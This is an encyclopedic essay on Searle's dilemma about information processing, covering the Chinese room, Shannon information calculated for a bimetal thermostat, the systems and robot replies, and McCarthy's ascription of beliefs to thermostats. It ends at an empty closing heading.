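# Searle's dilemma about information processing: syntax, semantics and the thermostat objection

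## Form, meaning and the senses of "information"

Searle's dilemma about information processing is an argument in the philosophy of mind that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980. Many cognitive scientists then more or less took for granted that brains and computers both process information, and that thinking consists in this shared activity. Searle replied that "information processing" is ambiguous. If it implies that the processor has states with meaning, computers do not process information. If it does not, thermostats and stomachs process information too, and the likeness between brain and computer matters very little.

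Piccinini and Scarantino (2010), in *Computation vs. information processing*, trace "computation" to mathematics, where Alan Turing and other logicians of the 1930s gave an exact account of step-by-step procedures. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used Turing's idea to describe the brain. "Information" came from engineers who worked on control systems and communication channels. Psychologists and neuroscientists took up both words around the middle of the century and soon used them almost interchangeably. So "the brain processes information" may be a claim about rules and symbols, statistics, or meaning, and the speaker may never have chosen among these.

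### Syntax and semantics

Syntax covers the properties of symbols that depend only on their form, together with the rules that operate on form alone. Semantics covers what symbols or states mean, refer to or are true of. A toy system shows how far the two can drift apart. It has two marks, a and b, and four rules for replacing a pair of neighbouring marks with a single one:

aa → a  ab → b  ba → b  bb → a

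Suppose a procedure repeatedly replaces the first two letters of a string, turning ab into b and bb into a. It changes abbb to bbb, then to ab, then to b. Anyone who can tell the two shapes apart can do this, and so can a machine. Here a and b are formal symbols, which are tokens that the person or machine identifies and manipulates by shape alone, whatever they may mean.

If a stands for an even number, b for an odd number, and replacement for addition, all four rules are true (two odd numbers do make an even one), and the worked string means that an even number plus three odd numbers is odd, as in 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17. But a could also stand for a positive number and b for a negative one, with replacement as multiplication. The four rules are still true, and the same string now means that a positive number times three negative numbers is negative, as in 2 × −3 × −5 × −7 = −210. The marks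 on the paper would also stay the same if a meant "leave the light switch alone" and b meant "flip it".

Programs consist of rules of this formal sort. In *Scientific American* in 1990, Searle gave the example of an instruction to print a 0 on a tape, move one square to the left and erase a 1. He concluded that one syntactic system has endlessly many possible interpretations, so syntax cannot by itself supply semantics.

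Form does limit the interpretations on which the rules preserve truth, though in this system it leaves more than one. If a means odd and b means even, and the operation is still addition, the first rule becomes the false claim that two odd numbers add up to an odd number. For this reason, logicians treat syntax and semantics separately. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how they first lay down the symbols and the rules for manipulating them, then provide a semantics separately if they want one. They need a further proof about the system to show that the manipulations preserve truth.

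### Intentionality, original and derived

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Despite its name, intentionality has no special connection with doing things on purpose. The psychologist Franz Brentano revived the term from medieval philosophy in the nineteenth century and held that intentionality is the mark of the mental.

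The belief that it is raining and the printed sentence "It is raining" are both about the weather, and both are false when the sky is clear. But the printed sentence is about rain only because readers of English take it that way. If English had developed differently, the same marks might have meant something else. The belief seems to need no reader. Someone who believes that it is raining does not first inspect a mark in her head and decide what it stands for. If she did, that decision would itself be a thought about something, and we would then have to explain what makes that thought about anything.

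Philosophers therefore say that the belief has original intentionality, which belongs to a state in its own right, while the sentence has derived intentionality, which comes from its makers, users or interpreters. Searle calls these "intrinsic" and "observer-relative". Even *Can a Machine Think?* (1997), which attacks Searle's argument at length, gives the distinction some weight. It compares a program's being about something with a book's being about something, and concedes that nobody would want to credit a book with thought for that reason.

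The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jerry Fodor, despite his many quarrels with Searle, among the supporters of the division between original and derived intentionality, and Daniel Dennett among those who reject it. Dennett thinks all intentionality is derived, including our own. Other critics accept original intentionality but deny that it takes a mind to produce it. They give the example of a photograph of Alan Turing, which is of Turing even if a visitor takes it for a picture of somebody else. It is a picture of Turing because of how it came about, and the visitor's interpretation is a hypothesis about its origin, which may be mistaken. If this is right, causal connections like those in a thermostat can produce some of the intentionality that Searle thinks only minds can produce.

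### How a bimetal thermostat works

The traditional wall thermostat contains a strip of two metals, commonly brass and steel, bonded face to face. Brass expands and shrinks more than steel as the temperature changes. Because the bond stops the metals from sliding along each other, the strip bends away from the brass side when the room warms and towards it when the room cools. One end of the strip is fixed. The free end carries an electrical contact, and a second contact sits a short distance away on the brass side. When the room gets cold enough, the two contacts touch, current flows through the control circuit, and the furnace starts. As the room warms, the strip bends back, the contacts separate, and the furnace stops. Turning the dial moves the second contact nearer or farther away, which changes the temperature at which the two meet.

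The account mentions metal, heat and current, and it leaves out nothing the device needs to work. The numbers on the dial do have derived meaning, because a manufacturer printed them for people to read. The closed contact is a harder case. A householder may well say it means that the room is too cold, but philosophers disagree about whether that describes something in the device or only the householder's way of looking at it.

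### Three senses of information

The engineering sense of "information" comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which addresses how to reproduce at one point a message, such as a telegram, selected at another. Shannon granted that messages often have meaning but set it aside: "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." What matters to the engineer is that the sender picked the message from a set of possible ones, because the equipment has to handle any of them.

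Shannon measured the size of such a choice with a logarithm. A relay with two stable positions can store one bit, and N relays can store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible states. When the options are not equally likely, the rarer one carries more information. An outcome of probability p yields log₂(1/p) bits. Piccinini and Scarantino imagine a source that produces one outcome with probability 0.9999 and another with probability 0.0001. The formula gives about 0.00014 bits for the common outcome and about 13.3 for the rare one. They add that a nonsense string such as "2#r %h@" can carry more Shannon information than the word "avocado" if the nonsense is less expected.

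Warren Weaver made the same point in his introduction to the book version of Shannon's theory, where he wrote that a message full of meaning and a message of pure nonsense may be exactly equal in information. He also cautioned, in a passage people quote less often, that the engineering may still be relevant to meaning even if meaning is irrelevant to the engineering.

Natural information is what one state reliably indicates about another, as smoke indicates fire. It comes from a physical connection and needs no sender, code or audience. Philosophers disagree about how tight the connection has to be. On the strict view, which Fred Dretske made the starting point of a theory of meaning, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if a law of nature ties the two together, so natural information cannot be false. Piccinini and Scarantino, in *Computation and information*, object that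 hardly any of the connections organisms and machines rely on are that strict, including the one between smoke and fire. They describe a looser view on which smoke carries information about fire because it significantly raises the probability of fire, so a signal can carry information about a fire even when there is none.

Another sense of "information" is meaningful content, such as what the words "there is smoke" carry about smoke. The connection between a signal and what it is about can rest on convention rather than a physical link. Piccinini and Scarantino allow that biological evolution can also establish the connection, as with the alarm calls that vervet monkeys give for different predators. They take the key difference from natural information to be that meaningful content can be wrong. In Paul Grice's examples, a patient's spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, whereas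 three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted and half the seats are empty.

Some philosophers, including Dretske, refuse to call false content "information". In *Information without truth*, Piccinini and Scarantino suggest that this refusal is appealing partly because people confuse natural with conventional meaning. Searle's dilemma depends little on how the word is used. It requires the notion of a state that can misrepresent things, and ordinary talk of misinformation plainly involves that notion.

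Piccinini and Scarantino use the remark "I have a toothache" to show that a single utterance can carry information in all three senses. It carries Shannon information if we can model its production as a random process that generates letters with certain probabilities. It carries natural information about a toothache if utterances of that kind reliably correlate with toothaches. It also carries meaningful content because the words mean something in English, even when a child says them falsely to get a day off school.

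### The thermostat in bits

Suppose that the room is cold half the time and warm half the time. Before anyone looks at the thermostat, the uncertainty about the room is one bit. In general, if one of two states has probability p, the uncertainty in bits, which Shannon called entropy, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is one half and 0 when either state is certain. If the contact closes exactly when the room is cold, observing it removes all the uncertainty, and the contact carries 1 bit of information about the room.

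Real contacts stick and corrode. Suppose this one is in the wrong position 10% of the time, equally often in a cold room and a warm one. Shannon explained why we can't simply deduct 10% and say it carries 0.9 bits. The right deduction is the uncertainty about what was sent that remains after the signal arrives. He took a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, of which 1% arrive wrong. Subtracting the ten errors would give 990 bits a second, but the receiver does not know which ten symbols are wrong. The remaining uncertainty is 81 bits a second, which leaves 919. If noise swamps the line completely, half the symbols still match by luck, so subtracting errors would credit the line with 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

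The same method works for the thermostat. An observer can be 90% sure that the room is cold when the contact is closed, and 90% sure that it is warm when the contact is open. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is H(0.1), about 0.47 bits. The contact therefore carries 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits, so a fault that occurs one time in ten removes nearly half the information.

Everything that went into the sum fits in a table of how often each combination occurs:

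| | Room cold | Room warm |
|---|---|---|
| Contact closed | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Contact open | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The table has no entry for what the contact means. The householder may take a closed contact to mean that the room is cold, an electrician may take it as a command to the furnace, and a third observer may see no meaning in it. The four numbers in the table are the same in each case, and so is the 0.53 calculated from them.

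The amount of information doesn't depend on which position of the contact we call wrong. A contact that is in the wrong position 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, the same as one that is wrong 10% of the time, because H(0.9) equals H(0.1). A contact that is always wrong carries a full bit, since a householder who has noticed the pattern can tell from it whether the room is cold. The figure does depend on how often the room is cold. If it is cold only 1% of the time, even a contact that is never wrong carries just 0.08 bits, because there was little uncertainty to remove.

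The thermostat also carries natural information about the room, at least on the looser view, because a closed contact raises the probability of cold from 0.5 to 0.9. Whether it carries meaningful content is a separate question. When the corroded contact closes in a warm room, one could say that the thermostat has misrepresented the temperature or merely that a piece of metal has stuck, and one cannot decide between these descriptions by calculating bits.

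### "No meaning" and "syntactic" are different claims

Writers often present the dilemma as a choice between a semantic reading of "information processing", on which the system has meaningful states, and a syntactic reading, on which it merely transforms inputs into outputs. The labels are convenient, but "syntactic" can wrongly suggest that any process without meaning manipulates formal symbols. Shannon information is a counterexample because it involves no meaning and needs no symbols or rules, only a set of alternatives with probabilities. As Piccinini and Scarantino point out, Shannon's messages may be continuous quantities, such as the voltage on a telephone line or the curve of a metal strip. The strip in a thermostat carries information about the room, although nothing in the thermostat applies a rule to a token because of the token's shape.

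The converse fails too. Shannon mentions a machine that computes the successive digits of π. It manipulates symbols by rule, but as a source it has zero entropy because each digit is fully determined. Piccinini and Scarantino generalise the point, arguing that most steps in a digital computation are deterministic, so the digits they produce generate no Shannon information. They also recognise a wider notion of computation, which covers any process that does not depend on the particular material carrying it out. Under that notion, all processing of Shannon information counts as computation. But in the narrower sense of manipulating digits by rule, which Turing's mathematics describes and which fits Searle's talk of formal symbols, a machine can have computation without Shannon information, or Shannon information without computation.

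This matters for the half of the dilemma that counts stomachs and thermostats as information processors. A stomach transforms food by chemistry that depends on what the food is made of. The strip in a thermostat covaries with the temperature, and a machine that computes π follows rules over digits. All three processes can go on without meaning anything to the system that carries them out, but this shared lack is not yet a reason to think that a computer does only what a stomach does.

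## Searle's case: computers have syntax and no semantics

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked a view he called strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program thereby explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle's main example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers can tell that he didn't eat the hamburger, though this is never stated. Schank's program could also print the right answer, because it contained a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle was careful not to attribute strong AI to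 Schank himself, and he said that his argument did not depend on the details of the program.

### The Chinese room

Searle proposes to test a theory of the mind by imagining that his own mind works as the theory says all minds do. He imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and isn't confident that he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with more English rules that tell him what shapes to hand back in response to the shapes he receives. He can follow all the rules by looking only at the shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

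These people also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about them as any English speaker would. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones, even though his answers look equally good in both languages. When he answers in Chinese, he does exactly what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concludes that if running the program doesn't make him understand the Chinese stories, it doesn't make a computer understand them either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks.

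The English stories help Searle's argument a good deal, though retellings often leave them out. Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and that the word is vague. He agrees, and says he understands English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. But his argument needs only one clear case of understanding and one clear case of its absence. The room provides both, because the same person understands the English stories but not the Chinese ones.

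The Chinese room is a stronger argument against the first claim of strong AI than against the second. If the program can run without anyone understanding, running it is not enough for understanding. But a program might still be part of what happens when people understand English. Searle admits he hasn't shown this to be false and says only that nobody has given the slightest reason to believe it.

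### The 1990 axioms

Ten years later Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, simplified the room to some baskets of symbols and a rule book, and turned the argument into a short proof:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

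Searle calls the first three lines axioms. Syntax would constitute semantics only if the two were the same thing, but it would suffice for semantics if it merely guaranteed that semantics was present. He adds the axiom that brains cause minds, and concludes that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He compares this to an electric engine, which must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast, whatever its mechanism.

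Searle's conclusion is narrower than the argument's reputation suggests. He denies that the right program guarantees a mind in whatever runs it, which could be a machine of old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. He does not claim that computers can't think. He says that brains think, and that they are computers in the trivial sense that a computer could simulate them at some level. He also leaves open whether people could make a thinking thing from silicon.

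Most of the dispute concerns the third axiom. Searle says that it is true by definition "at one level", and later that he takes it to be a logical truth. But the definitions seem to establish only that formal properties differ from meanings, and one property can guarantee a different one. For example, every flat triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, though these are different properties. The axiom therefore needs an argument, which the Chinese room is supposed to provide.

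The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who replied in the same issue of *Scientific American*, thought the Chinese room was a poor test. They imagined someone who waves a bar magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. Someone who shuffles symbols and notices no understanding might likewise be wrong to conclude that symbol manipulation can't produce it. Searle answers that electromagnetic waves have physical powers for scientists to discover, whereas 0s and 1s, considered as symbols, have no power except to bring about the next step of the program. The hardware has other physical powers, such as giving off heat and noise, but defenders of strong AI can't appeal to these because they hold that the hardware doesn't matter.

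In a second argument, Searle imagines that he gets bored in the room and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window decides that they are stock-market predictions. If shuffling the symbols produced a meaning by itself, would it be the Chinese one, the chess one or the financial one? The marks a and b raise the same difficulty, since they could stand for even and odd numbers or for positive and negative ones. The same limit also applies. The woman can decide that a symbol stands for a rise in the price of copper, but not that the resulting string makes a coherent forecast. Searle says that the number of possible interpretations is unlimited, but he doesn't consider how many would still fit after a long conversation.

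### The dilemma

Searle makes his argument about information processing near the end of the 1980 paper, where he asks why anyone ever mistook a simulation of thinking for thinking. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. He thinks many cognitive scientists believe thinking is different because brains and computers both process information, while fires and rainstorms don't. In their view, a computer can only imitate the form of a fire, but if it runs the same program as a brain, it processes information just as the brain does, and information processing is the essence of the mental.

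Searle objects that this answer "rests on an ambiguity" in the notion of information. People process information when they think about a problem in arithmetic, or read a story and answer questions about it. Searle says a computer doesn't process information in this sense. If someone types in "2 plus 2 equals?", the machine prints "4", but to the machine that mark doesn't stand for a number or anything else. Storing another line that states what "4" stands for wouldn't help, because it would only give the computer more uninterpreted symbols.

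He then states the dilemma in a few sentences, which come to this:

1. Either "information processing" implies that intentionality is part of the process, or it does not.
2. If it does (the semantic reading), a programmed computer does not process information. It only manipulates formal symbols.
3. If it does not (the syntactic reading), a computer processes information only in the sense in which adding machines, typewriters, stomachs, thermostats, rainstorms and hurricanes do. At some level of description, each takes something in, transforms it and puts something out, and outside observers have to interpret what goes in and comes out as information.
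4. Whatever a computer shares with hurricanes does not make it like a mind.
5. So information processing establishes no similarity between the computer and the brain on either reading.

The fourth premise is not in Searle's text, but the argument needs it.

If "information processing" is meant semantically, defenders of strong AI have an interesting claim about minds, but it doesn't apply to computers. Read syntactically, the claim applies to computers but also to rainstorms, which were the defenders' own example of something that doesn't process information. If Searle is right, their answer seemed convincing only because people switched between the two senses, using the weaker one to show that computers process information and the stronger one to show that this matters.

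Even if every premise is true, the dilemma only removes one argument for strong AI, since computers might resemble minds in some other way. The second premise also needs support. Someone who thinks that a computer could come to understand stories by running the right program will deny it, and Searle would have to respond with the Chinese room thought experiment. The semantic side of the dilemma is therefore exactly as strong as that thought experiment.

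### Are there only two options?

Taken literally, the first premise can't be false, since any notion of information processing either implies intentionality or doesn't. But the notions that don't imply it vary widely. The loosest requires only that something goes in and something else comes out, which is true of a hurricane. A much stricter one requires a machine that follows rules over digits, like the one that computes π. The list of examples shows only that the loosest notion applies to hurricanes and stomachs. If some stricter notion requires no meaning and still excludes hurricanes, the third premise is false as it stands. Defenders of strong AI would still have to show that the stricter notion has something to do with minds.

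Searle might reply that everything also satisfies the stricter notion. He remarks in the 1980 paper that "everything is a digital computer", but gives no argument for it there. He later went further and claimed that syntax itself depends on an observer. Without a claim like this, his list mixes things that differ in obvious ways. A typewriter has a fixed set of keys and characters, and each key prints its own character. It is hard to say what in a hurricane would correspond to these.

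The "4" on the screen means four to the person at the keyboard, so if derived intentionality were enough, computers would process information on the semantic reading too. That won't help strong AI, because a typewriter's output also has derived meaning. A better argument for strong AI is that some information processing might produce intentionality, given the right organisation or the right connections to the world, even if the phrase "information processing" might not imply it. Similarly, the word "combustion" doesn't imply motion, but burning petrol in an engine drives a car. Searle can't rule this out by defining a phrase. He has to answer two replies he had met on his lecture tours, one of which appeals to organisation and the other to connections with the world.

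### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, which Searle associates with Berkeley, the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but the larger system he belongs to does. That system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Searle's argument as follows. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. Defenders of the systems reply agree that Searle would understand nothing, but they deny that he is the system running the program. If they are right, the room supports neither Searle's third axiom of 1990, that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics, nor the second premise of the dilemma.

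Searle responds by imagining the whole system inside the man, who memorises the ledger and all the symbols, does the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The man still doesn't understand Chinese. Some people told Searle that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two aren't even remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

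The journal printed more than two dozen commentaries alongside the paper. In one, Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that systems often run inside other systems that lack their abilities. A computer's hardware may be unable to sort a list or multiply polynomials, although programs that run on it can do both. He suggested asking whether the room understands Chinese. If we ask in Chinese, the written answer is an indignant yes, but if we ask the man in English, he says no. Wilensky thought the example misleads us because the man is so much cleverer than his job requires. If we replaced him with a device that could only match shapes, we would be much less tempted to identify it with the system.

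Donald Walter, of the Brain Research Institute in Los Angeles, made a similar point with a thermostat. A bimetal strip can't keep a room's temperature within limits by itself, and neither can a furnace, but the two together can. Likewise, neither of Searle's retinas can see, and neither can either of his optic nerves, but Searle can. In his published response, Searle wrote that he could find no arguments in Walter's commentary, only a few weak analogies.

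Part of Searle's case against the systems reply is disbelief that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could understand it in conjunction with "bits of paper". Walter's thermostat shows why disbelief isn't enough, since a whole can do what none of its parts can do. Having the man memorise the rules avoids this objection, because he is then the whole system. But Searle now has to argue from the whole to its parts, concluding that nothing inside the man understands Chinese because the man doesn't. This inference isn't safe either. A house doesn't bend when it warms up, but the strip in its thermostat does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a closer case from the philosopher Jack Copeland: modules in our brains may solve the tensor equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although few of us could solve such equations ourselves.

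The encyclopedia also describes David Cole's version of the reply, in which running the program might create a mind distinct from both the man and the whole system. If people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. One program might even answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, showing different memories in each language and denying in each any knowledge of the other. If someone understands these questions, it is not Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether anyone understands them.

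Cole's conclusion is conditional. Wilensky was just as careful, and said that the systems reply blocks Searle's proof without establishing that the room understands anything. Walter's analogy has a similar gap. We can check with a thermometer that a strip and a furnace regulate the temperature. The closest equivalent test for understanding is Turing's, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. Searle designed the room to show that a system could pass this test without understanding, so he is entitled to ask what other reason there is to think that the system understands Chinese.

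### Stomachs and hurricanes

As far as Searle can tell, people credit the system with understanding only because it has the right inputs and outputs and a program in between. But at some level of description his stomach also has inputs, outputs and a program connecting them. If that were reason enough, his stomach, heart and liver would understand something too. Since nobody wants to say this, he thinks we have no good reason to say that the system understands.

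Searle anticipates the obvious objection that the room takes in and gives out information, while the stomach takes in food. He replies that, to the man in the room, the Chinese contains no more information than the food does. It is information only to the programmers and interpreters, who could also treat what goes into and comes out of the man's stomach as information.

But a stomach's output is harder to interpret as answers to questions than the room's is. An observer can read the room's output using the Chinese she knew before the exchange began, and the same knowledge will let her read its answers to questions nobody has thought of yet. With the stomach, she would have to work out each answer herself and then invent a code that translates the gastric juices into that answer. This suggests that the room differs from the stomach in a way that doesn't depend on the observer, though it doesn't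 prove that the room understands.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had proposed another way to exclude stomachs, by counting a process as cognitive only if a person's beliefs can affect it. Searle replied that the content of his beliefs can upset his digestion. It can, but an upset stomach is a poor example of a process that responds to a belief's content. Someone who learns that the hamburger was burned will change her answer about whether the man ate it, and that change makes sense given what she has learned, in a way that indigestion caused by a belief does not.

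The stomach argument relies on Searle's requirement that any science of the mind distinguish mental systems from nonmental ones by something in the systems themselves. If the distinction depended on the observer, an observer could treat people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental. Searle cites John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who claimed that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle argues that if this is literally true, "the mind is everywhere", and strong AI cannot tell us how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which is what we wanted to know.

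Searle demands that a theory of the mind count people in and thermostats out, and that facts about the systems decide which is which. A theory can meet the second demand and fail the first. Suppose someone holds that every device that corrects departures from a set temperature has a belief about the temperature. Whether a device does this is a fact about the device and doesn't depend on an observer, but the theory counts thermostats in along with people. Searle would reject it for that reason. He says openly that he is asserting, without argument, that thermostats have no beliefs. He regards this as one of the facts from which the study of the mind begins, so in his view a theory that denies it is false. The third premise of the dilemma conflates the two demands, since it is the claim both that hurricanes process information and that observers are responsible for this.

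Searle requires a theory of mind to distinguish systems that have minds from systems that don't. His own account places the difference in the causal powers of brains, which produce intentionality as other organs produce milk or bile. He doesn't say which powers these are, and Walter complained about the omission. The neuropsychologist John Marshall asked how Searle would recognise a silicon mind without an abstract description of what it shared with a brain, which was what AI researchers were looking for. Searle answered that nobody knows how the brain produces mental phenomena, but that it evidently does. This reply is reasonable but limited. It separates people from thermostats, but leaves later research to determine where the boundary lies.

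### The robot reply

In the other reply, which Searle associates with Yale, the computer is inside a robot. The robot sees through a television camera, and the program controls its arms and legs so that it can walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. The reply is that such a robot would really understand things, unlike a computer that only receives and prints symbols.

Defenders of the robot reply accept that a program alone isn't enough, so they needn't dispute Searle's third axiom from 1990. But they argue that a computer inside a robot has more than syntax, because its symbols are causally connected to hamburgers and nails. They therefore reject the dilemma's second premise, at least for robots.

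Searle first points out that if understanding requires causal relations with the outside world, it isn't solely a matter of manipulating formal symbols, so they have conceded that strong AI's claim was wrong. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the arms and legs. He doesn't know this, and since the symbols from the camera are just more squiggles to him, he understands as little as before. He thinks the robot has no intentional states either, since it moves as it does because of its wiring and its program.

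Daniel Dennett asked what would happen if the robot were Searle's own body. Searle replied that it depends on the details of the story. If the rules tell him to pass the salt whenever somebody holds up a certain sign, he will soon guess that the sign means "pass the salt". But he would then be starting to learn Chinese by noticing what the signs go with, and the program by itself would not have taught him. Searle thus concedes that contact with the world can lead to meaning when something in the system can notice the connections, and he leaves open whether that something has to be a person.

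Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program does not suffice for having beliefs. But he thought the right causal links between symbols and things would make the difference, and that a little man in the robot's head was plainly the wrong kind of link. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, his objection is that it is a fallacy to infer from the failure of this link that no link would succeed. Searle answered with another dilemma. However egg foo yung causes its symbol to appear, either the man learns nothing from this and the symbol still means nothing to him, or he becomes aware of the connection. But awareness is itself an intentional state, so in the second case the explanation no longer relies on symbols and causes alone.

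This second dilemma is weaker than the first, because it assumes that a symbol in a system can have meaning only if someone in the system can tell what it means. We don't hold our own beliefs to this standard. A woman who believes that it is raining probably doesn't know which events in her brain are caused by rain. If causal connections help make her belief a belief about rain, they do so without her knowing about them.

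Many philosophers were coming to think that cameras and motors do help give a computer's symbols meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1981 that if a brain had been kept in a vat since birth while a computer fed it a virtual world, its words would not refer to brains or vats, because it would have had no contact with either. Searle disagreed, writing in his response to the commentators that if he were a brain in a vat he could have exactly the same mental states as he has now, although most of them would be false. If Searle is right about this, cameras and motors can't add meaning to a computer, whereas Putnam's view leaves open the possibility that they might.

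Fodor admitted that he couldn't say what the right causal connections are. This is a serious gap because simple causal connections are easy to find. Cold closes the contact in a thermostat at least as dependably as a hamburger triggers a symbol in a robot. Anyone who claims that the robot's symbol means "hamburger" must either find something the robot has and the thermostat lacks, or accept that the closed contact means "cold".

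## Accepting the thermostat: belief as a useful description

John McCarthy claimed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He admitted there that he was partly trying to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy, but he thought the claim harmless because it ascribed so little to thermostats.

John McCarthy distinguishes between legitimate and useful ascriptions of belief. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair it. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but of little use, since anyone can understand how its metal strip and electrical contacts work without doing so.

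Ascribing beliefs to a machine becomes more useful when we know less about its mechanism. Suppose a shared computer refuses to run a user's program. Perhaps the operating system believes that he has just had a turn, or that he has used up his quota. A programmer can test these guesses while knowing little about how the system works. Even a complete listing of the code might not help her much, because it doesn't show the machine's current state, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow.

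### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, its own beliefs or even whether the heat is on. It needn't understand the concept of "too cold", since those words belong to our language.

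McCarthy introduces a predicate B(s, p), which is true when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. One could write such a predicate for any object, so to avoid ascribing beliefs to everything, he adds criteria for telling good predicates from bad ones. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and include some of their own obvious consequences. They should change for good reasons, such as a new observation. As far as possible, the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. A smaller set of beliefs that accounts for everything the machine does is better than a larger one. A stone does nothing, so the smallest set that accounts for its behaviour is empty.

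The thermostat's three beliefs do well by these criteria because they come from observation and lead to actions that suit its goal. A more economical description might use only two beliefs, which would be enough for a bimetal thermostat whose contact is always closed below a certain temperature and open above it.

McCarthy concedes that ascribing beliefs and a goal to a single thermostat has only modest intellectual benefit. But thermostats can measure temperature in many ways, and the same beliefs and goal fit all of them, whereas the physical explanation changes with the design. This is a better reason for ascribing them than the convenience of the wording.

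He also describes a fault in his own heating. The upstairs was too hot, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Talking about beliefs helped because it distinguished a wrong reading from a correct reading that had no effect. Still, a plumber could draw the same distinction by asking whether the sensor or the valve was broken, so Searle can accept all this and treat "believed" as shorthand.

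### The candle and the number one

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy protests that he never meant all machines have beliefs. He does not ascribe them to telephones, light switches or calculators. He considers it useful to ascribe beliefs only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, as it sometimes is with thermostats. For example, a parent can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child knows nothing about the thermostat's brass and steel, but she knows what happens when you fool somebody, so she can predict the result correctly. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) cites a similar description in a manufacturer's instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control left on a radiator would "think"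 the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold.

The child finds the ascription useful, but a heating engineer doesn't need it. Usefulness therefore depends on the observer, as Searle says of the ascription as a whole. Legitimacy doesn't depend on the observer in this way, but it raises the original question again. We can say much the same of a thermostat if "she believes the room is too cold" means only that a woman is in a state that cold rooms normally cause and that makes her turn up the heating, but not if it also means that she has a mental state in Searle's sense.

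McCarthy compares the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, but arithmetic is simpler if it includes these cases. Without 0 and 1, 5 − 5 and 5 − 4 would have no answer. In the 1983 draft, the thermostat corresponds to 1 and a stone to 0.

The comparison between thermostats and the number 1 is persuasive only if simple and complex cases of belief obey the same laws, as small and large numbers do. McCarthy's criteria for good ascriptions are his candidates for such laws. But he calls them vague, and some don't apply to a thermostat because it doesn't reason or make assertions. Searle could also reply that number systems include 1 because it is a number, while whether a thermostat has beliefs is the point in dispute.

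In later notes, *Themes from John Searle* (1987), McCarthy responded to Searle's objections by describing "weak" mental qualities, which are properties of a system's internal state that correlate with its behaviour in some of the ways a person's genuine mental qualities do. He imagined a system that heats each room of a house to suit whoever is in it. A child might learn that if she carries her grandfather's pipe into her room, the system will think he came with her and make the room as warm as he likes it. McCarthy argued that a simple thermostat is continuous with systems like this one. He added that the distinction between weak and genuine mental qualities wasn't clear to him, even though the word "weak" looks like a concession to Searle.

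### The intentional stance

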